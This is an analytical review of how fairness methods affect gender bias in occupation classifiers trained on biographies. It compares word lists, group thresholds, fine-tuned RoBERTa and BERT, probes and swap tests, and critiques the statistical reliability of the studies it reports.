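To see which words might explain these differences, Cheng and Mackey compared the coefficients of two word-list classifiers, the one used with group thresholds and the one trained separately by gender. They looked at the six occupations with the greatest gender imbalance, which were surgeon, software engineer, composer, nurse, dietitian and yoga teacher.

For group thresholds, the researchers list "miss", "mom", "wife", "mother" and "husband". For separate classifiers, they list "girls", "women", "gender", "loves", "mother", "romance", "daughter", "sister" and "female". "Miss" could appear because they deleted "mr", "mrs" and "ms" but not "miss".

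They present these as words that one classifier weights more heavily than the other, but their rule does not require that. A word qualifies for a classifier's list if it meets three conditions, where β is its weight in that classifier, β′ its weight in the other one and g its weight in the gender-norm scorer:

|β| > 0.5, |g| > 0.5 and |β| > 0.7 × |β′|

A word with a β of 0.8 and a β′ of 1.0 passes because 0.8 is more than 0.7, even though the other classifier gives the word more weight. It also passes with the two values swapped, which is how "mother" could end up on both lists.

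Words that appear on only one list are more informative. If "wife" qualifies for the group-threshold list in some occupation but not for the other list, its weight in the separate classifier must be either at most 0.5, or at most 0.7 times its weight in the group-threshold classifier. In both cases, the group-threshold classifier gives it more weight. Because each list combines six occupations, this shows that the weight is larger in at least one occupation, but not necessarily in all six.

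The lists are consistent with the earlier analysis of separate classifiers. In a model trained only on women's biographies, "husband" no longer helps tell women from men, so it may lose weight. A word such as "women" can gain weight if it distinguishes occupations among people of the same gender, as "women's health" might. "Romance" may be a legitimate cue for composers, because a romance is also a type of musical piece.

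But the rule does not depend on whether a weight is positive or negative, so a listed word could count for an occupation in one classifier and against it in the other. The study also does not specify whether the weights for separate classifiers come from the women's model or the men's. It gives no such lists for the reductions approach or adversarial training, the two methods that lowered ρ most, so readers cannot tell whether "mother" or "romance" lost influence under those methods.

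In plots of the surgeon classifiers with embeddings, many words had occupation weights closer to zero in the separate classifier than in the one used with group thresholds. This agrees with the separate classifier's slightly lower ρ, but the plots cover only one occupation.

### Professors who use other pronouns

Group thresholds and separate classifiers require the system to assign each person a gender, so they have no obvious rule for someone who uses "they" or "xe". To find biographies of such people, Cheng and Mackey read by hand a sample of 2,000 biographies that used "they", because the word often refers to several people.

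The table gives r_c for the 21 nonbinary professors and the 10,677 women professors. For separate classifiers, the researchers scored the nonbinary professors with both the women's model and the men's.

| Input | Group | Group thresholds | Reweighting | Separate classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | Nonbinary | 0.34 | 0.36 | 0.35 (women's), 0.32 (men's) |
| Word list | Women | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
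| Embeddings | Nonbinary | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.31 (both) |
| Embeddings | Women | −0.02 | −0.01 | −0.01 |

None of the methods changed the correlation much in either group. The correlations are higher for nonbinary professors, but this group has only 21 people. With a sample that small, a measured correlation of 0.34 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.1 to 0.7, so the data cannot show whether the classifiers treat nonbinary professors differently from women.

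### How much weight the comparison can bear

Each ρ comes from only 28 occupations. A standard approximation gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.69 to 0.93 for a ρ of 0.85, and 0.26 to 0.80 for a ρ of 0.59. Comparisons between the methods are more precise than these intervals would imply, because all the methods use the same occupations. However, Cheng and Mackey test only whether each ρ differs from zero, not whether the methods differ from one another.

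Small differences in ρ mean little. With 28 occupations, swapping the ranks of two occupations about seven places apart can lower ρ from 0.85 to 0.82, which is the whole difference between group thresholds and separate classifiers on embeddings. The drops to 0.59 and 0.55 on embeddings, and to 0.41 on word lists, are much larger and harder to attribute to chance.

The study does not report how much its results vary between training runs, but its two versions give some idea. For the covariance penalty on word lists, the gap was 8.6 points in the workshop version and 7.4 in the final one. The reported significance levels also appear to contain at least one error. Among the results for task-irrelevant words, a correlation of 0.44 is reported as significant but one of 0.46 is not, although both should come from the same 28 occupations.

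The gap for group thresholds is exactly zero probably because the thresholds were chosen on the same biographies used to measure it. On new biographies, they would normally leave small gaps, especially in occupations with few women or few men. This does not affect the proof that group thresholds preserve the order.

All the results come from one collection of English biographies, and the gender-norm scorer learns its norms from the same collection. Cheng and Mackey acknowledge that these norms change over time and that they did not examine how gender interacts with race or class. A classifier for CVs or job applications could show a different pattern, because people write those texts for a different purpose.

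No independent team appears to have repeated the comparison or used ρ to compare fairness methods on another dataset. *On the Within-Group Fairness of Screening Classifiers* (2023) addresses unfairness among members of the same group more broadly, but does not replicate the comparison. In *Algorithms for Hiring*, Blumberg reports that De-Arteaga expects the same kind of bias in tasks other than occupation prediction and wants more research on its extent and consequences in those tasks.

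## The methods compared on fine-tuned language models

Fine-tuning continues the training of an existing language model on a new task. It can change both the encoder and the final layer, so a fairness method can change how well the model encodes gender without changing how much its predictions depend on gendered words, or the reverse. When Cheng, Mackey and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, they examined only its predictions and found that social norm bias scores barely differed between methods. Other studies from 2022 and 2023 also measured how well the models encoded gender, but used small models that are now several generations old.

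### Five methods on five medical occupations

Brandl and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa, a model with about 120 million parameters, on 8,000 biographies of psychologists, surgeons, nurses, dentists and physicians, and tested it on another 1,000. They compared ordinary fine-tuning with oversampling, group DRO (applied to oversampled data), neutralisation, spectral decoupling and debiased focal loss. Spectral decoupling and debiased focal loss do not use gender labels. They are based on the assumption that very confident predictions come from shortcuts such as "she".

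Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, designed spectral decoupling for networks that learn one easy clue and neglect the rest. During training, an example changes a network in proportion to how wrong the prediction still is. If "she" alone soon raises the predicted probability of "nurse" to 0.99 for a nurse's biography, the remaining error is 0.01, and training hardly changes the weight on "ward". In one experiment, the researchers moved two classes of points slightly apart so that one coordinate was enough to separate them, and the network ignored the other coordinate. Spectral decoupling helped, but dropout and an L2 penalty on the weights did not.

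The method puts the penalty on the scores instead of the weights. With two classes, the loss for one example is

log(1 + e^(−yz)) + (λ/2)z²

where z is the log-odds, y is 1 or −1, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If λ is 0.1, the loss for a nurse is lowest when z is about 1.63, a probability of 0.84. Every nurse's biography has this same target. If "she" raises the score, either the female nurses overshoot the target or the male nurses fall short of it, and both increase the loss. This discourages the use of "she", but only if the training data include male nurses.

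Debiased focal loss adds a small second classifier, which predicts from the representation whether the occupation classifier will be right. Orgad and Belinkov (2022), in *BLIND*, adapted it to social bias. The loss for each biography is

(1 − s)^γ × (−log p)

where p is the predicted probability of the true occupation and s is the probability that the second classifier gave to the actual outcome, success or failure. With γ = 2, a biography with an s of 0.5 counts 25 times as much as one with an s of 0.9. The idea is that if success is predictable without knowing the task, the biography probably contains a shortcut. In practice, the second classifier gave the actual outcome a probability above 0.5 for 95% of the biographies that the occupation classifier got right and only 33% of those it got wrong. The method therefore mainly reduces the weight of easy biographies, whether "she" or "surgery"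 makes them easy.

### Gender gaps and probe accuracy

Brandl and colleagues measured performance with F1, which combines the true positive rate with precision (for example, the share of people classified as nurses who are nurses). F1 is 2PR / (P + R), where P is the precision and R is the true positive rate. A precision of 80% and a true positive rate of 50% give an F1 of 61.5. The table shows averages over the five occupations, and a positive gap means a higher score for women. The validation biographies are a separate set of 1,000 that the researchers used to choose their models.

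| Method | F1, men | F1, women | Gap, test | Gap, validation | Probe accuracy for gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 85.5 | 87.5 | +2.0 | −4.7 | 93.2% |
| Oversampling | 83.8 | 87.5 | +3.7 | −2.8 | 96.6% |
| Neutralisation | 82.5 | 86.8 | +4.2 | −1.0 | 65.4% |
| Group DRO | 84.2 | 86.4 | +2.2 | −4.1 | 98.2% |
| Spectral decoupling | 85.6 | 86.6 | +1.0 | −2.5 | 96.0% |
| Debiased focal loss | 84.5 | 86.4 | +1.9 | −0.5 | 96.2% |

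Neutralisation made gender harder for the probe to predict than any other method did, but it had the largest gap on the test biographies and one of the smallest on the validation biographies. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, it lowered the men's score by 3.0 points in the test set and 4.2 in the validation set, and the women's by less than one point in each. These similar changes widened the gap in the test set, where women were already ahead, and narrowed it in the validation set, where men had been ahead.

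The gaps are also imprecise. If the test set has the same make-up as the training set, it contains only about 19 male nurses and 24 female surgeons. Classifying one more male nurse correctly could raise the men's average by more than half a point. The test gaps therefore give little reason to prefer one method to another.

The differences in probe accuracy are easier to interpret. The researchers trained each probe on 3,000 biographies in five non-medical occupations, so it could not succeed just by recognising nurses and surgeons. With group DRO, the probe's error rate fell from 6.8% to 1.8%. Higher probe accuracy shows only that a model encodes gender more strongly, although Brandl and colleagues describe such models as more biased.

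Fairness methods do not always make a model encode group membership more strongly. The same team fine-tuned RoBERTa to predict which article of the European Convention on Human Rights a state had violated, and probed for whether the state was in Eastern Europe. Probe accuracy was 75.0% after ordinary fine-tuning. It fell to 69.6% with oversampling, 72.4% with spectral decoupling and 63.0% with debiased focal loss, and rose only with group DRO, to 76.2%. But the gap between the two groups of states grew with every method.

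### Training with only female nurses and male surgeons

In a control experiment, Brandl and colleagues kept only the training biographies of female nurses, female psychologists, male surgeons, male dentists and male physicians. They tested the models on both genders in all five occupations. Oversampling was impossible because there were no biographies of male nurses, for example, to duplicate.

| Method | Average F1, men | Average F1, women | F1, male nurses | F1, female surgeons |
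|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 45.9 | 34.6 | 0 | 14.8 |
| Neutralisation | 81.7 | 82.1 | 61.5 | 69.1 |
| Group DRO | 53.5 | 60.6 | 0 | 48.5 |
| Spectral decoupling | 48.7 | 50.5 | 0 | 38.7 |
| Debiased focal loss | 45.7 | 47.5 | 0 | 14.8 |

Only neutralisation identified any male nurses. The other methods change how much each example counts or how confident the model becomes, but no example in this training set contradicts the rule that nurses are women. Group DRO cannot reduce the loss on male nurses because the training set has none. Spectral decoupling gives every nurse the same target score, and a classifier can reach it using "she" alone.

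Spectral decoupling and debiased focal loss both reduced the gap between the men's and women's averages from 11.3 points to 1.8, but both classifiers misclassified every male nurse. A developer couldn't detect this failure from the gap alone.

When the researchers instead removed biographies to balance women and men within each occupation, ordinary fine-tuning scored 76.9 for male nurses and 73.9 for female surgeons, with an overall gap of 0.8 points. Also neutralising the balanced biographies changed little, giving scores of 74.1 and 73.5 and a gap of 0.6 points.

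### Which gendered words carried weight

For the models trained on the skewed biographies, Brandl and colleagues used layer-wise relevance propagation to list the words with the largest attributions. These are the explicit gender markers among them:

| Method | "Nurse", women's biographies | "Nurse", men's biographies | "Surgeon", women's biographies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | "mrs." 0.4, "she" 0.3 | "he" −0.3 | "she" −0.3, "her" −0.1 |
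| Group DRO | "mrs." 0.4, "she" 0.3, "ms." 0.2 | "he" −0.2 | "she" −0.3, "her" −0.2 |
| Spectral decoupling | "mrs." 0.2, "she" 0.1, "ms." 0.1 | "he" −0.1 | "she" −0.1 |
| Debiased focal loss | "she" 0.2, "mrs." 0.1, "ms." 0.1, "her" 0.1 | "he" −0.2 | "she" −0.2, "her" −0.1 |
| Neutralisation | none | none | none |

The word "she" counted towards "nurse" and against "surgeon" in every model whose texts contained it, and "he" counted against "nurse". These attributions are evidence that the models used gendered words in their predictions. Group DRO left the attributions almost as large as they were after ordinary fine-tuning.

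The smaller values for spectral decoupling are harder to interpret because the researchers rescaled the attributions with a softmax function, which turns them into shares. Spectral decoupling makes a model's scores small, and a softmax spreads the shares more evenly when scores are small. The share for "she" could then fall even if the word mattered as much as before relative to the others. They also rescaled positive and negative attributions separately, so the −0.3 for "he" is not comparable with the 0.2 for "nurse" in the same biographies.

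The lists provide little evidence about gender-correlated words. They contain only a few words for each occupation, and most of the others, such as "nursing" and "surgery", are legitimate cues. "Health" still counted against "surgeon" after neutralisation, but it could be a legitimate cue too. The lists also cover only the skewed training set, so they do not show whether the models with probe accuracies of 96.6% and 98.2% relied more on "she".

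### The effect of neutralising the test texts

Brandl and colleagues neutralised the test biographies as well as the training ones. The classifier trained on neutral text was therefore never given a biography that called a nurse "he", while the other classifiers were. This is a reasonable comparison of complete systems, because anyone who adopted neutralisation would edit new biographies in the same way. But the scores of 61.5 and 0 for male nurses do not show that training on neutral text removed RoBERTa's dependence on "he". Running the other classifiers on the neutralised test biographies would have shown how much of their failure came from the pronouns and titles.

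The edits also explain why no pronouns appear among that classifier's attributions, since a word that is absent from the text cannot receive one.

The probe result may have the same explanation. The researchers do not state whether they neutralised the 3,000 biographies used for probing. If they did, the probe's 65.4% accuracy mainly shows that the clues were missing from the text, not that the encoder had learned to discard them. De-Arteaga and colleagues' classifiers achieved a similar 65.5% to 68.2% on biographies without names and pronouns.

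### Encoding before and after retraining the final layer

Orgad and colleagues studied the same question with RoBERTa and all 28 occupations. They measured gender encoding by compression, which avoids some problems with probe accuracy. In a group with equal numbers of women and men, recording each person's gender takes one bit. If a probe can predict gender, the record can be shorter. Compression is the factor by which it shrinks, so a compression of 4 means about a quarter of a bit per person. Compression is also higher when the probe needs fewer examples to learn.

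They fine-tuned models on the original biographies, on oversampled or downsampled ones, and on biographies without first names and explicit gender markers. They then froze each encoder and retrained its final layer on the original, unbalanced data. The gaps below are average absolute true-positive-rate gaps in percentage points, and the correlations are between each occupation's gap and its share of women.

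| Training data | Compression of gender | Gap | Gap after retraining | Correlation | Correlation after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.12 | 8.5 | 8.9 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Oversampled | 8.52 | 7.7 | 9.3 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| Downsampled | 3.57 | 5.7 | 7.7 | 0.32 | 0.70 |
| Gender markers deleted | 1.70 | 7.2 | 7.1 | 0.70 | 0.71 |

Oversampling doubled the compression while slightly reducing the gap, so this study also found that oversampling increases the encoding of gender. But RoBERTa had a compression of 10.12 before any fine-tuning, so oversampling may preserve gender information that ordinary fine-tuning discards, without adding any.

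Downsampling produced the smallest gap but did not significantly change the encoding, and much of the bias returned when the final layer was retrained. Deleting gender markers reduced the gap less, but the reduction remained after retraining.

In another experiment, the team froze RoBERTa's encoder and trained only a final layer, which separates the encoding of gender from its use more cleanly. The average gap was 11.0 points with the original data, 5.8 with downsampled data and 5.5 with oversampled data. The encoding of gender was identical in all three cases, so the whole difference came from how the final layer used the representation.

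Encoding was more informative about models whose final layer had been retrained. Compression explained only 5% of the variation between models in the total true-positive-rate gap before retraining, but 45% after retraining on the original data. Developers who plan to reuse an encoder for another task therefore have more reason to worry about encoding than those who will keep the classifier unchanged.

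### Conflicting results on encoding

Debiased focal loss raised probe accuracy in Brandl and colleagues' experiment, but Orgad and Belinkov found the opposite with BERT on 28 occupations. Gender generally became harder to extract as they increased γ, even though the method never used gender labels. The studies used different models, occupations and types of probe, and Orgad and Belinkov chose the strongest settings that kept accuracy within 5% of the maximum. Either result could depend on such choices.

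The reduction in encoding did not shrink the average gap. On test data balanced by gender, BERT had an RMS gap of 13.6 points after ordinary fine-tuning and 13.7 with debiased focal loss, while accuracy fell from 86.4% to 82.6%. However, the correlation between the gaps and the share of women fell from 0.81 to 0.69. A version whose second classifier predicted gender instead of success had a smaller RMS gap of 12.2 points and a lower correlation of 0.60.

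Shen, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Does Representational Fairness Imply Empirical Fairness?*, compared a wider range of methods on how much gender information the representations encoded and how large the performance gaps between genders were. They trained a small network on BERT's fixed representations of biographies, without fine-tuning BERT itself.

| Method | Accuracy | RMS gap (points) | Probe accuracy for gender |
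|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 82.3% | 14.9 | 98.0% |
| Nullspace projection | 82.3% | 11.4 | 97.6% |
| Adversarial | 81.9% | 9.4 | 88.6% |
| FairBatch | 82.2% | 10.5 | 98.0% |
| Separate components, balanced | 83.7% | 9.6 | 100.0% |
| Contrastive | 82.1% | 15.7 | 76.3% |

FairBatch adjusts how often training draws examples from each group. The contrastive method pulls together the representations of people in the same occupation while mixing those of women and men. It hid gender best but had the largest gap. The network with separate components for each gender had one of the smallest gaps.

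Across all the methods, the correlation between hiding gender and having a small gap was −0.22. This is weak evidence of a negative relationship, because the researchers computed it from random samples simulated around the results of only five groups of methods. But the individual results show that a classifier can have either property without the other.

### Associations and performance gaps

Cabello, Jørgensen and Søgaard (2023) draw a related distinction between association bias and empirical fairness in *On the Independence of Association Bias and Empirical Fairness in Language Models*. Association bias concerns how a model represents words about a group, such as linking "he" more closely than "she" with "chef", while empirical fairness concerns whether the model works equally well for members of each group.

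In one thought experiment, southerners often use the word "northern" when they complain, and northerners never use it. A sentiment classifier therefore learns to treat "northern" as negative. Removing that association makes the classifier worse at recognising southerners' complaints and doesn't help northerners. A correction helps the group a word describes only if members of that group use the word more than other people do, or differently. This is often not the case. In one cited study, the names of male pop stars were among the best clues that a Chinese social media user was a young woman.

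Cabello and colleagues also compared 13 language models and found no consistent relationship between three measures of association bias and how well the models predicted the words that women and men would choose to complete a sentence. RoBERTa had one of the strongest associations on one measure but one of the smallest performance gaps. However, they report only the direction of each correlation, and with 13 models, a correlation weaker than about 0.55 could not be distinguished from zero.

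Brandl and colleagues interpret their results as confirming this independence. But the thought experiment applies less directly to biographies, because "she" appears far more often in women's biographies than in men's. Changing the weight on "she" therefore mostly affects predictions about women.

### Swap tests and more recent models

Swap tests give more direct evidence of whether a classifier uses gendered words. In a 2025 study of hate-speech detection, Wang and colleagues applied them to fine-tuned BERT and to Qwen3-4B, a newer language model that classified comments by following instructions. The table shows the results for gender. "Group balance" evens out the groups in the training data, and "group-class balance" also accounts for whether the comments are toxic.

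| Model and method | Accuracy | Average effect of swapping gender (points) | True-positive-rate gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, ordinary | 88.1% | 0.66 | 12.0 |
| BERT, group balance | 87.3% | 0.42 | 5.4 |
| BERT, group-class balance | 87.0% | 0.98 | 7.3 |
| BERT, dropout | 88.2% | 0.52 | 3.5 |
| Qwen3-4B, basic prompt | 79.8% | 2.41 | 3.7 |
| Qwen3-4B, with examples | 80.7% | 3.34 | 9.2 |
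| Qwen3-4B, fairness instruction | 79.8% | 1.83 | 5.2 |

Group-class balance narrowed BERT's gap by about 40% but made its predictions depend about 50% more on the swapped words, which is evidence that BERT used those words more. For race, both kinds of balancing increased the effect of a swap, from 3.17 points to 3.79 and 4.43. For religion, however, group-class balance reduced the effect from 1.27 points to 0.71.

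In Qwen3-4B, an instruction to be fair reduced the effect of swapping gender by about a quarter but widened the true-positive-rate gap. Adding examples to the prompt increased both.

Tests of newer models on biographies have measured gaps between predictions for women and men, but not dependence on gendered words. Of the 16 models in the experiment by Kher and colleagues, only SmolLM2-1.7B had an unusually small difference between the occupations predicted for women and men, at 13.3%. However, its accuracy was only 28.7%. Always answering "professor" would have been right for 30.0% of the biographies, with no difference between women and men.

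*Bi-directional Bias Attribution* compares ways of correcting Llama 3.1 without training it on biographies. Before correction, the model had an RMS gap of 28.5 points and an accuracy of 72.4%. Adding a prefix to the prompt left the gap almost unchanged, at 28.9 points. Self-debiasing reduced the gap to 25.9 points and raised accuracy to 76.5%. DDP had the highest accuracy of the three methods, at 77.1%, but increased the gap to 30.4 points.
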